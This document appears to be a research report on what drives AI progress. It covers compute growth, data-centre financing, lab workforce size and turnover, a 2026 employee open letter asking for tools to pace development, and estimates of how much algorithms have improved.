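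The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. Both depend on the same chips, so the difference comes from spending. Capital spending at the five largest cloud companies grows by about 70% a year and the compute each dollar buys grows by about 49%, which together give the 2.5-fold growth (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). The annual growth factor for spending on the largest training runs is twice the cloud companies' 1.7.

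If both trends continue, the largest runs will have to take a larger share of the world's new computing power each year, or run for longer:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× | 25× | 125× |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | 2.5× | 6.3× | 15.6× |
| Increase needed from a larger share or longer runs | 2× | 4× | 8× |

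Longer runs can't provide much of the eightfold increase. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer that started later, with better chips and methods, could overtake it. The trend reaches this limit around May 2027 (confidence interval August 2025 to September 2029). If so, longer runs would add only about 15% more compute after the end of 2026, and the largest runs would still need about seven times their present share of the chips.

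A sevenfold rise is possible because OpenAI's final training runs use a small share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and development, and in 2024 final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute. Multiplying these shares puts final training runs at 0.5% to 0.8% of the world's AI compute, and seven times that is about 4 or 5%. The figures come from different years, so this is only a rough estimate. The chips exist, but OpenAI would have to outbid other users for them or take them from its own experiments and customers.

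OpenAI has been outbidding other users for computing power. Its supply quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's analysis supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the stock and that their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the stock triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

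The effect on AI progress would be large but gradual. If the share stopped rising now, training compute would grow 2.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and gains that would have taken three years would take about four.

Each number in this projection could be wrong. Few data exist on the training compute of closed models since early 2025, so growth may already have fallen below fivefold a year. Epoch AI notes that the 2.5-fold growth in sales may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Developers can also use old chips. If the whole stock kept tripling each year, the largest runs would need 4.6 times their present share after three years, not eight times. But if sales keep growing only 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to the same rate.

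Newer chips may also do more than their peak computing power suggests. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Developers could serve the same customers with fewer chips and use the rest for training.

### Final runs, experiments and customers

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which an estimated 10%, or about $500 million, went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research.

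To find out whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run as follows:

cost = training compute / (peak chip speed × utilisation) × rental price

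Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s, which are Nvidia chips made for China, takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, for a video model, and falls to about 12% if the video models are left out of the final runs. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. Only MiniMax's share fits this expectation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of arithmetic operations than of spending.

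Estimates of the split between R&D and inference cover different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving more to R&D in 2024. Figures collected by Epoch AI show a larger R&D share at three other developers:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
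| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures are less reliable than the other two because they come from press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year.

A developer that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs could make those runs up to ten times larger without more chips. It could do this only once, and it would have to give up the experiments that raise algorithmic efficiency. Diverting chips from serving customers would reduce revenue, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

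### How investment could slow

Lenders and shareholders could become unwilling to fund data centres. Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for them with money from their own operations. Epoch AI compared capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Capital expenditure was growing by 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, so spending would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting date of this simple extrapolation moved that date about three months earlier or later.

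The results for that quarter were close to the projection. The combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62 billion over twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. For the quarter alone, it was negative at every company except Microsoft. Alphabet and Meta went negative sooner than the trend implied, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and later that year for Meta, although a fine and a large purchase of inventory contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over several years, but its further growth depends on savings, loans or new shares. Alphabet had sold $85 billion in shares earlier in the year, as The Decoder reports.

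After the October results, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day and Amazon's fell roughly 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4%, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. AI spending was only part of the reason for the falls, as both companies had missed profit forecasts and growth in Google's search business had slowed. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital spending by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries by suppliers, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

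Smaller companies came under more pressure. CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in one week in October, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on Financial Times reporting. Some of its bonds traded at prices typical of companies in distress. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, and the Australian company Firmus Grid postponed or shelved plans to sell shares to the public. SB Energy was seeking a reported valuation of $50 billion although none of its data centres were operating, according to *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026).

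Bryant writes that borrowing costs are rising and lenders are becoming choosier. Construction delays make lending riskier, because a site earns nothing until it opens and a late developer can lose its tenant. The London company Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing power, but Anthropic may be able to cancel the contract without penalty if Nscale delivers late.

Revenue could also fall short of what the build-out requires. Google reported that servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of six years, made up about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter. If the same share applied to the roughly $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026, that year's equipment would have to earn back about $80 billion annually, before power, staff and interest. Another year of building would add at least as much. Annual revenue from generative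 AI was approaching $200 billion in August, according to an outside estimate cited by You and Bye. Some of the equipment also supports advertising and ordinary cloud services, so AI revenue need not cover the whole cost. But companies can't easily withdraw from their plans if sales disappoint. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI predicted that this kind of uncertainty would lead investors to pay for one expansion at a time, waiting to see what each one earned before deciding on the next. Growth would slow even if every expansion paid off.

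The size of the economy sets a more distant limit. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to Epoch AI. At 70% growth a year, it would exceed 8% of today's world output in four years. For new computing power to grow fourfold a year at the current rate of chip improvement, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year and would reach 19% of today's world output after three years. Spending could reach that level only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

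If annual capital spending reached a limit and stayed flat, better chips would still increase the computing power it buys by about half each year.

### Whether revenue can pay for the build-out

Nvidia does not expect a sharp slowdown soon. In November it raised its forecast for revenue growth in its next financial year to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If performance per dollar keeps improving at its current rate, that revenue growth would keep the computing power sold each year growing about 2.5-fold annually.

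Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the first thing to limit leading AI companies. It cites a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders later committed nearly $50 billion in debt, of which about $35 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A separate company borrows this money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses Anthropic's payments to repay the lenders. Another $15 billion pays for five data centres under similar arrangements.

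Most of these lenders also had backing from Broadcom or Google. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt for the chips, and Google backed rent payments on the data centres. Investors lent $4.5 billion for the chips without a guarantee, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The rate was higher partly because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last. These deals show that lenders will finance Anthropic when a richer supplier shares the risk. Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom, so a slump would reduce their income just as the guarantees fell due. Much of the debt also dates from early 2026, before the strains of the autumn.

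Anthropic's annualised revenue reached a reported $65 billion by the end of July, while Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $40 billion in August, less than the roughly $50 billion it budgeted for compute in 2026. Together, the two companies were earning more than their computing cost, although they also had to pay staff and other expenses.

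This can continue only if revenue keeps pace with computing bills, which have been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to twofold a year while its bills kept quadrupling, the bills would overtake revenue in about eight months. The company would then have to borrow, sell more shares or buy computing power more slowly.

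## Records of the research workforce: its size, its newcomers and its willingness

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates it spent on compute and infrastructure. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, takes this figure and an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month from the company's updated prospectus. The two figures imply a workforce of about 5,300.

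Few staff counts for leading AI companies are as recent or as well founded as this one, and even it doesn't separate researchers from sales staff. Estimates of how many people work on better AI methods have to rely on indirect evidence from papers, conferences, degrees and company headcounts.

### Papers, conferences and degrees

Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, counts English-language AI publications in computer science. They rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of roughly 9% a year. Growth in 2024 was 6.3%.

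Publications are a poor guide to the workforce behind the strongest models. Companies produced only 11.5% of the 2024 papers, compared with 68% from universities, yet they released 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities released one. Industry papers, not counting collaborations with universities, made up 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024. As companies publish less, publication records leave out many of the people working most closely on the most advanced models.

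Attendance at major AI conferences reached 101,120 in 2025, including people who watched online. NeurIPS, the largest, had 26,380. It is hard to estimate the number of researchers from attendance, because some people attend several conferences and many attendees are students or recruiters. It is even harder to estimate it from submissions, because active researchers submit several papers a year and often send a rejected paper to the next conference.

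The available counts of AI doctorates are hard to reconcile. The database that Stanford HAI uses lists only about 760 AI dissertations for 2024. A separate dataset, from the company Zeki, identifies 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, of whom 42% have a PhD. At 760 dissertations a year, producing that many PhDs would take more than a century. Probably the database misses most AI dissertations and many of these people took their doctorates in other subjects. Most of the remaining 58% have a master's or bachelor's degree, so even a complete count of doctorates would miss much of the workforce.

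Zeki's data cover about 520,000 people in 21 countries, not including China. Anthropic's entire staff equals about 1% of that number. The leading companies are therefore far from running out of people with some record in AI, although they may still run short of the people they most want.

### Company headcounts

Company headcounts are a closer measure of the people who build the strongest models. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. If Anthropic reached 5,300 by the third quarter of 2026, its staff nearly tripled each year on average.

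*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that staff grows 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind, Google's AI division. Epoch AI's figures give 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. The prospectus supports the 3-fold rate. Market research firms often report more employees than the press does, and the post finds no explanation for the gap.

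The usual figure of two- to threefold growth therefore fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than it fits Google. Comparisons between companies are also rough, because Epoch AI's *AI Companies* counts all permanent staff at OpenAI but only the main AI division at a company like Google, whose lawyers and salespeople mostly work outside that division.

A larger problem is that the mix of jobs has changed. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. According to 钛媒体's *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026), a Chinese news article, research positions fell from 23% of OpenAI's recruitment in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024. These figures may overstate the decline, since many people who run experiments are called engineers. Job openings are also an imperfect guide to hiring, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires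 or none.

Some estimates in the economic models need revising if research staff grew more slowly than total staff. Whitfill and Wu used headcounts of all employees and assumed that the ratio of research staff to other staff stayed constant from 2014 to 2024. Tadepalli's return of 1.07 on inference efficiency likewise relies on staff growth of 2.4-fold a year. If research staff grew only 1.7-fold a year, each researcher would have achieved more, and the same gains in efficiency would imply a return of about 1.8, well above the threshold for acceleration.

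### Migration to the United States

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, and by 80% in the last year alone. The report's detailed figures are for net flow, or arrivals minus departures. As a twelve-month average, net flow peaked at about 325 in 2022 and fell to 26 in 2025, which means the country still gains more of these workers than it loses.

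If the averages are monthly, the net gain was about 3,900 people in the peak year and about 310 in 2025. Even the larger number is less than 2% of the AI authors and inventors already in the country, so the fall in migration has had little direct effect on the size of the American workforce. It could still affect the leading companies if they depend on a few exceptional immigrants.

Worldwide, the effect is smaller still, because a researcher who stays in India or Germany can keep working on AI, though perhaps with fewer chips. Zeki's data doesn't cover China, so it can't show how many researchers now stay there. Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

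### How newcomers become productive

When a company's staff doubles in a year, at least half of them have been there for less than a year. At Anthropic's growth rate, the share is about two thirds. Both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models while they grew this fast, so hiring so many people has not stopped progress. But many of the new staff had already worked for rivals, so we can't infer much from this about how quickly complete beginners learn.

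Newcomers to AI research can probably become productive quickly. Most of the mathematics in current AI research is linear algebra, calculus and probability, which physicists and mathematicians already know. Much of the daily work is building and repairing large programs, which software engineers already do. A newcomer can also test an idea on a small model and see the result within hours or days.

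Some newcomers have done important work. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was a theoretical physicist before leading a 2020 study of how language models improve with size. Aidan Gomez was an undergraduate intern at Google when he helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google and OpenAI have run residencies in which they pay people from other fields to do research alongside experienced staff for several months or a year.

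These are famous cases, and people tend to forget the newcomers who contributed little. A fair test would follow everyone who entered the field, record how long each person took to make a first useful contribution, and calculate what share of the key papers came from recent entrants. Such data are scarce, so the case that newcomers learn fast depends mostly on anecdotes and on the companies' growth.

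Public code and papers help people prepare for AI research before anyone hires them. Stanford HAI counts about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, although only about 207,000 have at least ten endorsements from users. Researchers posted more than 62,000 AI papers in open repositories in 2024. AI models can explain these papers and help a beginner write the code to repeat an experiment.

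Newcomers can study the general techniques anywhere, but the newest methods are harder to learn from outside the companies that develop them. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and a newcomer has to join a leading company to learn how it trains its best model.

### Whether more people means faster progress

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared several decades of AI output with the supply of computing power and labour. They used this formula, where K is computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations and A is productivity:

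output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Doubling the workforce in this formula raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by only 15%. Computing power still accounts for most of the growth because it doubled about every two years. At a weight of 0.2, five doublings of computing power double output once, which takes about ten years. Papers and patents also doubled about every ten years. Performance on machine learning benchmarks doubled much faster, every two and a half to three years, partly because AI's share of all computing power was probably rising.

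The weight of 0.8 comes from the share of value added that American research organisations spend on pay. Today's leading AI companies spend a much smaller share on pay. If Anthropic still uses 60% of its compute for research and development, as it did in 2025, it spends about $6 billion a quarter on that compute and at most $1.7 billion on the people who use it. By the same reasoning, labour's weight would be no more than 0.22, and doubling the research staff would raise output by at most 16%. This rough calculation assumes that companies pay for each input in proportion to its contribution, and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1.

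How short researchers are of compute depends on the size of their experiments. OpenAI's computing supply quadrupled in 2025 while its staff roughly doubled, so the average employee had about twice as much computing power as before. But if the largest training runs grew fivefold, as the industry trend suggests, OpenAI could run only 0.8 times as many experiments at that scale, or about 0.4 times as many per employee. Adding researchers therefore helps mainly when they can answer their questions with small experiments.

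Training new staff also takes up experienced staff's time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose each newcomer produces half as much as an experienced researcher in the first year and takes up a fifth of one experienced researcher's time. A team that doubles in size then produces 1.3 times as much as before, and a team that triples produces 1.6 times as much. These numbers are only illustrative, but for the same reasons output can lag well behind headcount during rapid hiring, until the newcomers have learned the work.

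Duplicated work, which the Jones model represents with the exponent λ, is a more lasting loss. Secrecy probably increases it. When a company doesn't publish its training methods, its rivals repeat the same experiments, including those that failed.

### Pay and poaching

If a few people produce most of the important results, headcount is a poor guide to how fast a company can progress. Companies' pay offers suggest that they believe this. A researcher who left Meta in September 2026 had joined a year earlier with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, according to Kabir. The package is nearly 800 times what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year.

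Employees other than such stars are also highly paid. Average pay at Anthropic is about $1.3 million a year. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards. This could mean that many employees are very productive, or that companies with plentiful money are bidding for the same people. The cost of share awards also depends on a company's valuation, which can rise without any change in what its staff achieve.

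Money doesn't guarantee that researchers stay. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who also co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper. 钛媒体 reports that he left less than two years later to lead OpenAI's research on model architecture. The price also covered technology, so it overstates what Google was willing to pay for one researcher.

*#2 AI Labs*, which summarizes a study of staff turnover, reports that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move in the other direction.

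Poaching affects which company leads more than how fast the whole field moves, because it adds no researchers to the field. It may speed the field up a little, since people who change jobs bring knowledge that can save their new colleagues from repeating some work. Some of the best-known moves have little to do with research. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, lists a leading AI researcher from Meta alongside a marketing chief and a manager of sales partnerships.

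### How interest has risen and fallen

Researchers and funders have lost interest in AI before, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain cut most of its support for university AI research. The American defence research agency, DARPA, also reduced its funding. Interest returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and companies closed their AI groups. Some researchers stopped calling their work AI, which makes it hard to say how many left the field.

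The AI winters of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 don't stand out in Douglas and Verstyuk's data, but this is only weak evidence that the winters did little harm. Before 2000 the data have only one observation per decade, so a slump of a few years could fall between two observations. Their measure of labour also includes computing occupations in general, which could have grown while AI shrank.

Strong results brought people back to the field. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and technology companies began to compete for researchers who could build such systems. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a similar effect on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's staff grew from 52 in 2016 to 375 in February 2023, or about 1.4-fold a year. It then more than doubled before the end of 2023. ChatGPT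 attracted money as well as people, so we can't tell from the hiring figures how much of the growth came from greater interest in AI and how much from greater ability to pay for it.

The AI winters suggest that a long run of disappointing results could reverse this growth, because people would have less reason to enter the field and companies would have less money to hire them.

### The July 2026 employee letter

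Researchers can also become reluctant because their work is succeeding. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They argue that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

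The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for future coordination, not a call to slow down now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

There were 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Sutskever, whose work in 2012 helped start the AI boom.

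Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, and press reports imply that OpenAI has about 4,400 in 2026, for a total of roughly 9,700. Even if every signatory worked for one of these two companies, they would make up only about one in seven of the staff. Their seniority gives them more influence than that share suggests, particularly if a few people produce most of the results. But they gave up little by signing, since they promised neither to leave nor to work more slowly. People who had already left over such worries could not sign as current employees.

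The letter is therefore better evidence of support for a collective slowdown than of reduced effort. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment alongside the letter that going slower would give people time to make the transition go well, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position similarly and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the "need" to slow development.

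Such views have so far done little to change Anthropic's behaviour. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's October prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. Its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

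## Statistical studies and retraining experiments that divide the credit

A new AI model usually has both more training compute and better methods than its predecessor, so a higher score doesn't show which contributed more. Some researchers have tried to separate the two statistically by comparing the scores of hundreds of models. Others have retrained old designs alongside new ones and measured the difference.

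### The residual method

Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they normally estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and credit the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity. Economists subtract the growth that extra workers and machines can explain and treat the remainder, known as the Solow residual, as technical progress. In both cases, the remainder also includes any factors the analyst left out and any errors in the factors included.

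Suppose two models earn the same score. One came out in 2023 and used 10²⁵ FLOP. The other came out in 2025 and used an estimated 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute needed for that score fell tenfold in two years, so algorithmic efficiency seems to have grown 3.2-fold a year. But few companies publish their training compute, and the estimate for the newer model could easily be wrong by a factor of three:

| True compute of the newer model | Fall in compute needed | Efficiency growth per year |
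|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 33× | 5.8× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10× | 3.2× |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3× | 1.8× |

If the estimates for both models are too high by the same factor, the errors cancel out. Errors that differ between models distort the result most when the models came out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

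### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. They fitted a formula of this form:

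loss = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. One term is the error from too small a model, and the other is the error from too little text. Time t is in years, and g and h are the yearly gains in how well models use parameters and text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g × h each year.

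The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three. Ho and colleagues tested around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar result.

The rate of progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it supplied slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. For the improvement in performance, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% to compute. They warned that no pair of models in their data showed a compute saving near 22,000-fold.

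Anson Ho, who co-led that study, compared it with later estimates in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Most of the later estimates concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes the training that teaches a model to reason. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used a statistical model, as did the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Aaron Scher instead picked fixed levels of capability and tracked how quickly the compute needed to reach them fell.

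| Estimate | Stages of training covered | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Study behind the ECI, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The 2024 study's range is wider than the original one because Ho's essay uses updated data. The ranges for Scher and Ho's own 2026 figure are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals.

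Ho's tenfold figure is a best guess rather than a calculation, and Ho says it might change from day to day. It is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it counts post-training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the first reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But developers publish so little about their post-training compute that nobody can measure a yearly trend for it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker as also covering the whole process, and put it at 3.5-fold, so even estimates that are meant to cover the same things differ by a factor of about three.

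Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough check. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this difference that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

Whitfill has also pointed out that the 2024 study's formula treats all developers as equally good at any given date. If the developers with the best methods also tend to have the most compute, some of the credit that belongs to methods goes to compute instead. Other patterns could bias the result in the opposite direction. Ho concedes that true growth could be up to nine times slower than the study found.

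The higher estimates are also hard to reconcile with the visible changes in model design. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, it should be about a million times as efficient. Yet Ho notes that the two have fairly similar designs.

### Retraining old designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They swapped out one innovation at a time in a small, modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The innovations included better ways to represent word order and to adjust parameters during training.

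Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern design with an LSTM, a leading type of language model before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that the modern design would need 21.7 times less compute, but testing all the changes together showed a saving of only 7.9-fold, because the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into units, and designs that use only part of the network for each word raised the total to about 76-fold, which still left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

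The researchers then trained each design at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the savings changed with scale. For each design they fitted

loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−exponent)

where 1.9 is the loss that would remain however good the model, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for a Transformer without the main changes made since 2017. These are almost the same, so the later changes help about equally at any scale. For the LSTM the exponent was only 0.067.

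A lower exponent means that extra compute helps less. If the Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to keep up. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change that matters more at large scale, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In their 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much training text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model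 called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The old rule did little harm in small training runs but wasted more compute as runs grew.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level on the trend for notable models in 2023, the gains over an LSTM come to:

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
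| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

This equals 2.1-fold a year and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data or omitted innovations might account for it. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and another way of making the same change gave a much wider range. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. A more basic worry is that LSTMs might scale better with equally careful tuning, since developers have spent years learning to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs.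 The final experiments took only three days on eight graphics chips, so researchers at a large company could repeat them at a far larger scale.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the residual method can show progress when nobody has invented anything. They imagine a developer that trains the same Transformer design every year with increasing amounts of compute. The developer's algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an earlier Transformer.

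### If compute stopped growing

This type of progress would stop as soon as training compute stopped growing, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs would stay the same. New methods that work best at large scale would also become harder to discover. They may look unremarkable in small tests or even make small models worse, so researchers without access to large runs would probably discard them. Conversely, according to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good in small runs but failed in large ones.

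If compute stopped growing, methods that work equally well at every scale would still improve, but perhaps slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or around 30% a year. At that rate, the 225-fold increase in effective compute that takes two years on current trends would take more than 20. That is too pessimistic as a forecast because it leaves out better data and post-training.

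Cunningham and colleagues object that researchers may have favoured methods for large training runs because their employers kept buying more chips. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do.

Past data can't settle this, because training compute at the leading companies has never stayed flat for long. But Ho notes that models improved during the year before the February essay without much growth in training compute. This suggests progress can come from other sources, though a year is short and the compute estimates are poor.

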